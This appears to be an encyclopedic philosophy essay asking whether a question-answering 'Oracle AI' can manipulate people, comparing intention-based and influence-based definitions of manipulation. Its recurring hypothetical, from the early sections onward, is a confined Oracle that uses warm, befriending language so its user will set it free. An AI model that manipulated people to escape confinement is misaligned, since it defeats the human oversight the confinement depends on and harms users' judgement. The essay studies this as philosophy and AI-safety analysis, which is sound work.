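# Can an AI that only answers questions manipulate people? The Oracle AI thought experiment

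## The Oracle AI and the puzzle about manipulation

An Oracle AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that can only answer questions. It has no body and controls no other machines, so it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. AI safety researchers took up the idea as a way to use a very capable machine while limiting the harm it could do.

Many people judge that a machine that only answers questions could still manipulate those who consult it. Most philosophical accounts of manipulation are hard to reconcile with this judgment, because they hold that manipulating someone requires an intention or a motive, and a machine may have neither. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson took up this puzzle about what manipulation is in "Manipulative machines" (2022). The Oracle case suits the puzzle well because it involves little besides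 the answers and their effect on a reader.

### Why anyone would want a machine that only answers

The name "Oracle AI" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) saw no strong reason to treat human-level intelligence as a ceiling for AI. They worried that a system well above that level would have great power to direct the future by its own goals, which might be flawed. Solving this problem in general had proved considerably harder than expected. An Oracle reduces the danger because it can act on its goals only by answering questions. They concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

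Bostrom returned to the Oracle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), comparing it with other "castes" of AI (summarized for a reading group in Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 15*). A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly toward distant objectives. A tool does not pursue goals. The genie looks more dangerous than the Oracle because it acts on the world, whereas people can inspect an Oracle's blueprint before building anything. Anyone willing to physically confine a genie might therefore do better to limit its access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead. Bostrom did not think this ranking was secure, though, because each caste could more or less emulate the others, and people can still use an Oracle that works as intended for bad ends.

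The philosopher David Chalmers had already considered confinement more broadly in *The Singularity* (2010). He pointed out that AI systems that share a physical environment with humans could compete with them for space and energy, and could physically harm them, so it makes sense to develop such systems first inside a simulated world. He argued that the ideal, a simulated world from which nothing leaks, is impossible or at least pointless, because even watching the system lets some information out, and a system with no effect on people would be of no use or interest to them. He still thought confinement almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

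The point is even clearer with an Oracle, because its answers are meant to affect people. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume perfect confinement but note that "the AI can affect the world through its answers." Somebody reads an answer and sells shares, prescribes a drug, or votes differently. They write about Oracles manipulating users without defining the word, and they count news-aggregation programs, which deliver stories that reinforce their readers' views, as very weak manipulative Oracles that exist today. This loose usage may be good enough for designing safer machines, but it doesn't explain what makes the influence manipulation.

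A pocket calculator, one of Bostrom's examples of a narrow superintelligent oracle, answers questions without manipulating anyone, so answering questions is surely not manipulative in itself. The puzzle is what a much more capable machine could do by choosing what to tell people and how to word it, and why it would choose one wording over others that answer the question equally well.

### The befriending case

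Pepp and colleagues give the example of an Oracle that befriends its user. People have confined the Oracle but can set it free. It answers in warm language because this makes the user attached to it and therefore willing to release it.

The befriending case seems manipulative because the warm wording is there for its effect on the user. Suppose instead that a program's answers are courteous only because its makers like courtesy, and a lonely user grows fond of it anyway. The fondness may be unfortunate, but few people would call it the result of manipulation.

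Every answer in this case could be accurate, and the Oracle makes no threat. It also gives the user no reason to release it, and the user's fondness for it is no evidence that it is safe to free. Chalmers noted that release from confinement would presumably be a human decision, and here the influence affects the judgement that the confinement depends on. The user makes a grave choice for reasons that have almost nothing to do with its merits, so it is understandable that people call this manipulation.

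The Oracle might use phrasings that get results because it has a plan, or because its training process kept those phrasings, with nothing in the machine that anyone would call a plan. People who feel sure that the Oracle manipulates its user may be tacitly assuming a plan.

### What people mean by manipulation

In everyday speech, "manipulation" covers a variety of tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantively revised in March 2026) introduces them through an example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has tried giving her reasons, without success, and he is unwilling to use force. He might charm her into wanting to please him, exaggerate the advantages of his option, nag her, make her feel guilty, let her know that he will sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Some of these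 tactics have familiar names, such as the guilt trip, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making her doubt her judgement).

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion, which works by force or threat, and from rational persuasion, which works by giving people reasons. This contrast isn't enough to define manipulation, because plenty of harmless influence is also neither coercion nor rational persuasion. For example, someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make a good impression, and one good suit is poor evidence that the impression is accurate, but it would be odd to call that manipulating the interviewer.

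What else does manipulation take? Most answers fall roughly into three families, and each fits some of Irving's tactics better than others.

One family of accounts holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the model case if it worked the way people imagine, with a hidden message making someone buy a drink without any deliberation. Taken literally, this account excludes everything Irving does, since Tonya still thinks about her choice. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate, knowing that patients are more likely to agree than if they hear of a 10% fatality rate, but it has trouble with nagging, such as a teenager's repeated requests for a new phone, because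 the target easily notices it.

Trickery accounts say that a manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state. This is often a false belief, but it can also be a misplaced emotion or too much attention to something that hardly matters. The standard example is Iago, who feeds Othello's jealousy until it destroys him. Charm, nagging and peer pressure are difficult cases for these accounts because they can apparently work without causing any faulty mental state.

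The pressure family of accounts places manipulation on a scale between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient still isn't convinced that the drug is the best option, but takes it for the sake of the relationship. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way, so their accounts mainly add cases that the other two families leave out, rather than offer a rival definition.

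The befriending case does not clearly fit any of the three. The user can see that the Oracle is warm, though perhaps not why. The Oracle tricks the user only if the attachment counts as a faulty state, or rests on a false belief that the Oracle is fond of the user in return. It pressures the user only if refusing to release it has come to feel like letting down a friend. But befriending the user is more or less charm, the first tactic on the encyclopedia's list. If Irving manipulates Tonya by charming her, anyone who thinks the Oracle does something different in kind has to explain the difference.

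What counts as manipulation is a separate question from when manipulation is wrong. Suppose that Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and that Irving, an interrogator, plays on her feelings until she reveals where it is. Most people would call this manipulation and also think it justified. Partly because of such cases, philosophers have mostly avoided making wrongness part of the definition of manipulation. Someone could therefore hold that the Oracle manipulates its user but does no wrong by doing so, since a machine may not be the sort of thing that does wrong. Someone could also hold that the Oracle does enormous harm without manipulating anyone. The danger doesn't depend on the definition either, because an Oracle that used a user's affection to escape would be free whether or not philosophers called the process manipulation.

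### Intentions and other states of mind

Philosophers call a state "intentional" if it is about something, a technical sense that has little to do with acting on purpose. The belief that the train is late is about the train, and a desire for coffee is about coffee. An intention is the kind of intentional state a person is in when they are set on doing something or bringing it about.

The distinction matters because a machine might have some of these states and lack others. An Oracle that answers questions about people well may need something like beliefs about them, including beliefs about which wordings make them attached. But those beliefs alone would not give it the aim of making people attached, just as a psychologist can know what would make a patient dependent and have no intention of doing it.

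In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short restatement of their paper, Pepp and colleagues describe what most philosophers working on manipulation think. On this view, a manipulator has an intention or motive, conscious or not, to influence what the target does, and also shows too little concern for the target as an agent, someone who makes up her own mind. The condition about concern is hard to spell out, but the first condition, the intention requirement, already raises a problem for machines, since algorithms do not seem to have intentions. Allowing unconscious motives accounts for people who manipulate without admitting it to themselves, but does not obviously account for machines.

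### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle comes down to three claims, each of them attractive:

1. An Oracle that behaves as in the befriending case manipulates its user.
2. Nothing manipulates unless it has an intention or motive to influence its target.
3. An Oracle could behave as in the befriending case without having any such intention or motive.

The last claim allows for an Oracle that has no intention or motive. The first claim implies that this Oracle manipulates its user, while the intention requirement implies that it does not. This contradiction follows only if the first claim covers every Oracle that behaves this way. Someone who says that the Oracle manipulates only if it really means to win the user over has rejected the first claim, and has accepted that two machines could send identical messages with the same effect while only one of them manipulates.

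The befriending case supports the first claim. Most of the literature supports the intention requirement, which explains why people who influence others by accident do not manipulate them. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the third claim. An algorithm tries out different kinds of content, layouts and notifications on the users of a website, and selects whatever increases some target behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on the site. It could well select influences that anybody would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. The befriending case works the same way, with turns of phrase in place of notifications and the user's willingness to release the machine as the target behaviour. The procedure consists of trial, measurement and selection, and nothing in it looks like intending an outcome.

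Nobody can consistently hold all three claims, so taking a position on the Oracle means rejecting one of them. The revised encyclopedia entry lists the options for manipulative technology in general, and the same options apply to the Oracle.

One option is to deny that manipulation requires any intention or state of mind, while keeping the other two claims. This leads to influence-centred accounts, which define manipulation by what happens to the target. Pepp and colleagues develop such an account, but add that the behaviour must occur partly because it tends to have that influence.

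The opposite answer is to keep the intention requirement and conclude that an Oracle without intentions does not manipulate anyone, even if it seems to. According to the encyclopedia, many people will find both answers unappealing. That is probably right, and it is why there is a list of possible answers.

A gentler way to give up the first claim is to say that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, while machines manipulate in a looser sense, or exert what Sven Nyholm calls "manipulation-like" influences. On this view, the Oracle does not strictly manipulate its user, and people who say it does are speaking loosely. The encyclopedia cites Pepp and colleagues' 2022 paper for the looser sense, but they are not committed to it. In the Cardiff University restatement, they say they are optimistic about an account without intentions.

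Michael Klenk proposes defining manipulation as influence that disregards whether it shows people reasons. The Oracle's warm phrasing seems to fit this definition, since it persists whether or not it gives the user any reason to release the machine. On Klenk's view, manipulation doesn't require an intention to influence, but it still depends on something about the influencer. The obvious objection is that something without a mind may not be able to disregard anything.

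According to the last entry on the list, an algorithm is manipulative when its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulative ways of interacting with users. This revises a simpler idea that many people have when they hear the puzzle, that the machine is only an instrument and the people behind it are the real manipulators. Pepp and colleagues challenge the simpler idea with an invented example. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows users of all political views extreme right-wing propaganda paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are repelled but cannot look away. At least the repelled viewers seem to be victims of manipulation, but the engineer did not foresee this and was not trying to manipulate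 them.

The Oracle is an even harder case for the simpler view, on which the makers' intentions make an AI's language manipulative. The Oracle's makers confined it, presumably because they did not want it loose, so a user who grows attached and releases it does what they were trying to prevent. Their intentions therefore cannot make its warm language manipulative. Their carelessness might, which is the advantage of the repaired version of the view. But the repaired version has an odd consequence. Two Oracles could behave identically, and yet only one would be manipulating its users, because its engineers had been less careful years before.

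Every option on the list accepts the third claim, but that claim can also be denied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in a passage that Grace reproduces that a system needs goals even to work out its answers. If such goals amount to intentions or motives toward the user, the puzzle disappears without any change to the concept of manipulation. An ameliorative approach asks which concept of manipulation would best serve people's legitimate purposes, rather than which concept they now have. On that approach, the conflict between the three claims is a reason to choose among them, and current usage does not settle the choice.

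The befriending case is easier to judge as manipulation, because affection is plainly a bad reason to release a dangerous machine. Three other cases are harder to classify. In the forecasting case, the Oracle's prediction changes the outcome it predicts. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, for example, a company that would have made a profit of 6 makes 7.8 because investors and consumers react to an Oracle's forecast of 6. In the selective case, the Oracle says only true things but chooses them for what they will lead the user to believe or do, much as an advertisement can be accurate in every line and still arouse suspicion because of what it includes. In the arguing case, the Oracle gives the user a sound argument, but only because it will persuade the user. The Oracle then treats reasons as "causal levers", which is how Claudia Mills says manipulators treat them.

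## The view that manipulation requires an intention or motive

The simplest solution to the puzzle is to keep the intention requirement and accept that an Oracle without intentions or motives manipulates nobody. Many people find this hard to believe, so the requirement needs good arguments, and it has several. But its defenders run into difficulties when they have to say what a manipulator must intend and whether the manipulator must be aware of intending it.

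### Why an intention seems necessary

A definition of manipulation that mentions only the effect on the target covers too much. Pepp and colleagues give an example of this in their Cardiff University article, although they want to drop the requirement of an intention or motive. Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without engaging his judgement, but nobody would say that the stranger manipulated him.

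The obvious explanation is that the stranger wasn't trying to do anything to Daniel. Suppose someone who wanted Daniel to relapse had hired the lookalike to sit at the next table. Daniel would see and feel exactly the same things, but he would have been manipulated. The first difference that comes to mind is the intention, though Pepp and colleagues think they can distinguish the two cases without mentioning intentions.

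The philosopher Robert Noggle gave a more general argument in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He pointed out that the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and harmless in another. Describing starving children in vivid detail is moral persuasion if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering its proper weight, but manipulation if the speaker wants to soften the listener up before asking for a loan. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match the patient's own beliefs about what to do is providing therapy. But according to a well-known story, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students used conditioning to manipulate him, paying attention only when he stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. A list of manipulative techniques therefore can't separate the manipulative cases from the harmless ones. Noggle concluded that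 the difference lies in the influencer's intent, specifically the direction in which the influencer means to move the other person's state of mind.

On this view, whether warmth is manipulative depends on the motive behind it. A nurse may be warm with a frightened patient so that the patient can take in what the doctor said, and a con artist may be equally warm with a pensioner in order to cheat them. An opponent can answer that the effects also differ, since the patient ends up thinking more clearly and the pensioner less clearly. But the con artist has still behaved manipulatively even if the pensioner's daughter happens to phone before the warmth has any effect.

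Noggle also compared manipulation with lying. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying, while someone who asserts what he disbelieves is lying even if it turns out to be true. Noggle thought that accusing a sincere person of manipulation makes no more sense than accusing an honest but mistaken person of lying. This may be the best argument for applying the requirement to machines. A thermometer stuck at twenty degrees misleads people, but nobody would say that it lies. The comparison is weakened, however, by a difference in vocabulary. English has the word "misleading" for what a broken thermometer does, but no equally handy word for something that influences people as a manipulator does without the intention. People may therefore use "manipulation" whether or not the intention is present.

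His last argument is that there is little point in forbidding people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it. If manipulation depends on the influencer's intention, the influencer is always in a position to know. This argument is less secure than the others because it assumes that people know their own intentions.

### What a manipulator has to intend

Teachers and doctors intend to influence people, so an intention to influence cannot be enough for manipulation. Noggle's 1996 definition specifies a further aim. He pictured beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what the person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, a person acts manipulatively when she tries to make someone's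 beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these norms.

The definition covers much more than deception. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks to make her give his preference more weight than she should. She already knows what he wants to eat, so he isn't trying to change her beliefs. In another example, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because he can bully her more easily when she is anxious.

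Reasonable people disagree about which emotion a situation calls for and which facts are relevant to it, so Noggle had to decide whose view of the norms counts, and he chose the influencer's. Hansel manipulates because he himself thinks his preference should count for less that evening. Using anyone else's view would have broken the parallel with lying and allowed people to manipulate without knowing it. Noggle accepted that, by this standard, a racist who stirs up fears he sincerely thinks are warranted does not manipulate his listeners, though he added that the racist may be doing something worse. The same goes for an advertiser who believes the advertisement.

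Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, took these consequences further with two imagined cases. In the first, a racist school principal uses a condescending voice to frighten a student and keep her from thinking clearly, because he believes that fear and submission are the right state for someone like her. In the second, Egon values only the satisfaction of his own desires and sincerely believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve him. He constantly lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings, but he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal for them. Noggle's definition therefore implies that Egon never manipulates anyone, which is very hard to accept.

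Michael Klenk raised a different problem in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, arguing that many manipulators do not aim at any failing in their targets. In one of his examples, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. Mark wants her to eat the lunch and does not care whether her beliefs and emotions meet some norm. Another of his examples is a school cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that students will take more of the healthy dishes. The manager wants them to eat better, and if they choose without thinking, that is at most a side effect.

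Marcia Baron's account fits these cases better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron (2014) argued that manipulation doesn't require an intention to lead someone astray. It is enough to aim at getting the other person to do what one wants and to be reckless about how one does it. Such recklessness shows too little concern for the other person as an agent. Mark has this aim, and he plainly doesn't care what his threat does to Carola's ability to decide for herself. He would have been just as satisfied if she had liked the food. Requiring that he also intend to damage her thinking would excuse people who don't care what damage they do.

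Egon also counts as a manipulator on Baron's account, because he aims to get his way and doesn't mind how. Werner's example therefore counts against Noggle's description of the intention, but not against the claim that manipulation requires some intention. The cafeteria manager's case is less clear, because it depends on whether arranging the food shows too little concern for the students' own judgement.

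Baron added that manipulators need not be aware of the intention, so they need not think of what they are doing as manipulation. For example, a father may sigh heavily whenever his daughter mentions moving abroad. He may be sad and think that is the only reason he sighs. If he sighs to keep her at home, he is still manipulating her, though he could sincerely deny it.

It isn't entirely clear what the recklessness has to be about. In 2003 Baron described manipulativeness as a vice of excess, that of trying too hard, or in the wrong way, to influence other people. The encyclopedia objects that a person can show such excess by pressing rational arguments on someone who has made clear they are unwelcome, which is tiresome and disrespectful but doesn't seem manipulative. The 2014 account can avoid this objection if the recklessness is about whether the method leaves room for the other person's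 judgement, since unwelcome arguments usually do. Unlike Baron, Klenk drops the aim and keeps only the lack of care, so his view is a separate answer to the puzzle.

### Joan and Neal

Kate Manne (2014) presents the best-known challenge to the requirement. Her character Joan feels that some of her relatives neglect her, and she sends them lavish presents. In Manne's account, it seems right to say both that the presents are a manipulative way of making the relatives feel guilty and that Joan does not consciously intend this.

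Someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intention can deny that Joan is being manipulative. But people often don't realize why they do such things, even when others do, and this view implies that the more thoroughly they deceive themselves, the more innocent they are. It seems better to drop the awareness requirement, as Baron does.

But Joan's case doesn't show that manipulation can occur without any motive. Imagine another aunt, who gives equally lavish presents to everybody she knows because she enjoys giving. Her neglectful relatives feel just as guilty when the parcels arrive, but she isn't manipulating them. The aunts differ in why they give. If Joan's relatives began to telephone every Sunday, her presents would probably become more modest, while the other aunt's would stay the same. Joan's motive is what makes her giving manipulative, and most philosophers now state the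 requirement in a way that allows for unconscious motives.

Manne seems to accept this much. In an earlier conference paper, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* (2012), she treated it as a fairly innocuous assumption that manipulative behaviour is intentional, though she added that intentional behaviour need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person. Her main example there is the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness. Amélie convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to come back before he died. She manipulates the widow even though she wishes her well. So the intention that manipulation requires need not be malicious, and an Oracle that meant its user no harm could still manipulate them.

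Neal, another of Manne's characters, manipulates while trying not to. More generally, Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to". This claim is stronger than the one about Joan, because the person now consciously intends not to manipulate, but it is still compatible with having a motive. People who resolve not to snipe at a family dinner sometimes do, usually from a motive such as an old grievance. Neal would refute the requirement only if he had no conscious or unconscious motive to influence anyone, and it is not clear why anybody would then call his behaviour manipulative rather than merely unfortunate.

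Defenders of the requirement who count both Joan and Neal as manipulators have to give up Noggle's argument from rules. That argument depends on manipulators being able to tell that they are manipulating, but Joan can't tell, and Neal can tell only imperfectly at best.

The bigger problem with allowing unconscious motives is that the requirement may no longer exclude machines. If a motive can be unconscious, and can even work against what a person consciously intends, it is harder to say what makes it a motive. It could be that a motive explains why the behaviour occurs, as when Joan keeps giving presents because of the guilt they produce. But the Oracle also keeps using warm phrases because of the attachment they produce. If a motive is nothing more than this, the Oracle has one and meets the requirement.

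Defenders therefore need to say what Joan has and the Oracle lacks. They can say that Joan wants her relatives' attention and believes they owe it to her, and that these states also affect the rest of her life. She would be hurt if they forgot her birthday, and she would probably complain to her friends. An explanation that cites her motive draws on all of this, whereas the history of the Oracle's training may be enough to explain its phrasing. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the requirement excludes the Oracle only if the Oracle has no comparable states, and a definition of manipulation can't settle whether it does.

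### Where intention enters other definitions

Noggle and Baron state the requirement outright. Other philosophers build it into definitions that are mainly about something else.

Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The manipulator does this by using the target's own capacity to deliberate, so that her deliberation becomes part of someone else's plan and serves that person's ends. Renzo thinks this explains what is distinctive about the wrong of manipulation. It applies even when the manipulator is trying to help her reach one of her own goals, because the manipulator is still imposing the end of getting her there.

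A user who frees the Oracle out of fondness fits half of this definition well. The user deliberates, gives weight to fondness, which is no reason for release, and acts on it. But the other half applies only if the Oracle has ends that the user's thinking serves and a plan in which that thinking plays a part. Removing "intentionally" from Renzo's definition would therefore also remove most of his explanation of why manipulation wrongs people. The encyclopedia raises the separate problem that Renzo has to say which reasons he means, because a person's moral reasons, her self-interested reasons and her reasons as she sees them can differ.

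Intention is less obvious in the hidden-influence account. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly by "targeting and exploiting" weaknesses in how they decide. People normally target and exploit things on purpose. An algorithm that settles on whatever works can also be said to target weaknesses, but only in the sense that it ends up exploiting them without intending to. Anyone who holds the hidden-influence view must therefore choose between these two senses before judging whether the Oracle manipulates people.

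Like the teenager who nags for a phone, guilt trips are a counterexample to this account, because their targets often know exactly what the other person wants. Noggle similarly noted in 1996 that people can be quite aware that someone is tempting them or playing on their emotions, and give in anyway. According to Werner, the three defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that open influence is either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. This is hard to believe of nagging, because the tenth request for a phone contains no reason that was missing from the first, and a parent who gives in to get some quiet has hardly yielded to a threat.

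Some philosophers have tried to defend the idea by saying that the manipulator hides the intention rather than the influence. Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires only that they keep their intentions deniable. These versions explain Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but they don't obviously explain the teenager, whose intention is obvious. They also tie manipulation more closely to intention than the original account does, because a machine without intentions has none to hide.

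Noggle has since revised his theory, mainly to cover pressure as well as trickery. He now argues that pressure tactics work only when the target acts against her own better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone while believing it would be best to refuse. He counts this as a mistake, along with adopting a false belief or a misplaced emotion. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* therefore defines manipulation as "the attempt to get someone to make a mistake." This definition still requires an intention, because attempting something involves aiming at it in some sense.

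Noggle defended the resulting theory in a book in 2025 and restates it in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarizes the book's definition as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. By itself, this phrase describes only how an influence works, so a mindless Oracle could satisfy it. For example, a user who frees a dangerous Oracle out of fondness makes a mistake, whether they misjudge the danger or see it clearly and give in. The theory may still require intent, though, since the book has a chapter on perspective and intent. Although Noggle made intention central to manipulation in 1996, he is noncommittal about machines, and his encyclopedia entry lists possible answers without choosing among them.

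Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats intention as relevant to manipulation but not required for it. He argues that manipulation has no strict definition and that cases resemble the clearest examples to a greater or lesser degree. In the clearest examples, someone intentionally operates another person like a mechanism. The influence also gets into the target's head, exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has effects the target does not want, and departs from what people would expect in the situation. An Oracle without intentions could have all of these features except the intention. On Cohen's approach it would probably count as a fairly good example of manipulation, though a less clear one than a human confidence trickster. This approach doesn't give a yes or no answer, but it explains why people are inclined towards both.

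### Small children and habitual manipulators

If the requirement implied that many obvious manipulators do not manipulate, that would be a reason to doubt it, regardless of one's views about machines. The encyclopedia mentions two groups that might raise this problem. Children sometimes behave in ways that seem manipulative when they are too young to have the complicated intentions that some theories require. Some adults are manipulative by habit or personality, so it is unclear how much intention lies behind any particular act.

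Noggle replied in 1996 that most sulking children don't manipulate. He observed that children often have an inflated sense of their own importance and sincerely believe that others owe them attention. A child who sulks for attention with this belief is trying to move the parent toward what the child thinks is the right attitude. That may be selfish, but it isn't manipulative by Noggle's definition. The reply is consistent, but it implies that the more self-centred a child is, the less manipulative the child is. Egon, who is thoroughly self-centred, illustrates this consequence.

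A less demanding requirement fits young children better. A three-year-old who has learned that crying brings biscuits cries to get one. The child need not understand what a reason is or have any opinion about what the parent ought to feel. Baron's account requires an aim, which the child has, and recklessness. "Reckless" is an odd word for someone too young to know better, so a defender would do well to say that mere lack of concern is enough, and to treat the child's age as an excuse that affects blame but not whether the child manipulates.

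Newborn babies provide some support for the requirement. A newborn's cry is very effective at changing what adults do, and it probably exists because it is effective. Yet it would be strange to say that an hour-old baby was manipulating the midwife. A three-year-old can manipulate adults by crying, and the difference seems to be that the older child cries in order to get something. The comparison is imperfect because a newborn's cry is usually good evidence that the baby needs help, which gives adults a reason to respond.

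People who manipulate out of habit can still have a motive, so they are less of a problem for this view than they first appear. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, describes the manipulative behaviour of some patients with personality disorders as frequent, consistent and an integral part of how they deal with people. But an experienced driver also changes gear out of habit, without thinking about it, and still does it for a purpose. Bowers also suggests that manipulation by prisoners may be a low-key way of fighting back against a system that has taken away their freedom, and fighting back is a purpose. As in Joan's case, a defender of the view has to claim only that the manipulator has a motive, not that they have it in mind at the time.

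A defender of this view can therefore count both the children and the adults as manipulators, provided that manipulation requires only a simple and possibly unconscious aim or motive. Requiring a conscious plan to lead another person astray would exclude most of the children and some of the adults.

### What follows for the befriending case

On the intention view, whether the Oracle manipulates its user depends on whether it has intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, and which ones. An Oracle with none could still use warm phrases because training kept the ones that made users attached to it and willing to release it. It would have no beliefs about this effect and no desire for it, so on this view it would not be manipulating its user. It may still do immense harm, and the user's decision may be as badly grounded as one brought about by a manipulator, but the intention view treats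 the case like that of Daniel and the stranger.

On this view, the Oracle needs an aim as well as beliefs to manipulate anyone. It might know which wordings make people fond of it and use this knowledge only to answer a question about loneliness. If the Oracle wants to get out, chooses warm language for that purpose, and has no concern for whether the user is deciding well, it meets Baron's conditions for manipulation. It also meets Renzo's if it intends the user to act on something that is not a reason to release it.

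Noggle's 1996 definition is harder to satisfy, even for an Oracle with a rich mental life. If the Oracle sincerely believes that it deserves to be free and that affection for it is appropriate, it is trying to move the user toward what it regards as the right state of mind. By Noggle's definition, it is then offering the user a kind of counsel, like the sincere advertiser, rather than manipulating them. Few people who worry about Oracles would find this reassuring, which is another reason to prefer Baron's version of the requirement, on which sincerity about the goal does not excuse carelessness about the means.

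The view is hard to apply in practice because, as Noggle conceded, outsiders can seldom tell whether someone is acting manipulatively. To know whether Smith manipulates Jones by making him angry, an observer has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what Smith expects his own words to do. Noggle advised people to examine their own intentions instead of policing one another's. He added that friends and family are best placed to recognize manipulation because they know the manipulator's mind. A user who has grown fond of an Oracle may feel like a close friend. But the user would be judging the Oracle's motives by its apparent warmth, and the Oracle could have written the same messages whether or not it meant them.

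## The view that the influence itself makes it manipulation

A user who frees the Oracle out of fondness makes a bad decision, whatever was going on inside the machine. For this reason, influence-centred accounts leave the influencer's state of mind out of the definition of manipulation. On such an account, the Oracle in the befriending case manipulates its user even if it has no intentions.

### Barnhill's definition, clause by clause

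The philosopher Anne Barnhill published a definition of this kind in 2014. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, manipulation is "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" so that she falls short of the ideals for those states, in a way that is typically not in her self-interest or is likely not to be in the present context. This definition describes only an influence and its effect. Barnhill stays neutral on whether manipulation also requires intent, so someone who thinks it does can accept her definition and add that condition.

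The clauses are meant to handle counterexamples, which Barnhill works through one at a time in an earlier workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. Barnhill starts from Noggle's idea that manipulators try to move people's beliefs, desires and emotions away from their ideal settings, and considers it nearly right but too broad.

The word "directly" excludes drugs. In one of Barnhill's examples, Mike wants his daughter Janice to cancel a trip to Brazil. He secretly gives her ecstasy, which makes her more agreeable, and she cancels. Janice isn't deliberating well, but Barnhill doesn't count drugging as manipulation, because manipulation works on a person's psychology more immediately than a drug does. She admitted that "directly" was imprecise and asked her readers for help with it. An Oracle can only give people words, so it meets this clause on almost any reading.

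The clause about ideals explains why the same trick can be manipulative in one place and harmless in another. Someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make buyers keener. A baker puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will bring in passers-by. Barnhill counts only the house seller as a manipulator, because the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy a cookie but a bad reason to buy a house.

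The clause about self-interest is more surprising. Barnhill imagines the political adviser Karl Rove telling President George W. Bush that decisions which look tough will get him re-elected. Bush then approves torture and an invasion. A president who invades a country to stay in office falls far short of the ideals for motivation, but Barnhill thinks Rove has only given him information and advice. She does call it manipulation when, in her example, Vice President Dick Cheney gets the same decisions by flattering Bush's image of himself as a cowboy. The clause separates the two cases because too much self-interest usually serves a person's interests, while a need for flattery usually doesn't.

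The definition says "typically" because manipulation can still benefit its target. A nurse gets a stubborn heart patient to take his medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. The medicine is good for him, but people who base medical decisions on flirtation will not usually do well. The definition also refers to the present context, which covers traits that normally serve someone well but can harm them in a particular situation. Barnhill imagines that Rove is secretly working for Bush's opponent and stirs up Bush's cool rivalry with Princeton graduates, knowing that voters will notice it in a debate and dislike it. She calls such a trait a "contextual weakness" and suggests that manipulation is making someone succumb to a weakness.

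Unlike the 2014 definition, the draft includes the word "intentionally" and measures the target against the manipulator's own ideals. By that standard, an Oracle with no intentions, or with no opinion about how people ought to think, could not manipulate anyone. The 2014 definition leaves open whose ideals count, and according to the encyclopedia, Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

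### Wood on advertising and the market

In the same year, Allen Wood rejected the intention requirement. On his account, manipulation is influence that gets around or subverts a person's rational decision-making, and it doesn't require an individual manipulator. He counts both advertising and the market as manipulators.

This fits a passage the encyclopedia quotes, in which Wood argues that moral argument goes better if words like "coercion" and "manipulation" refer to objective facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. Whether an advertisement subverted a shopper's reasoning is such a fact, and one can investigate it without knowing what the marketers intended.

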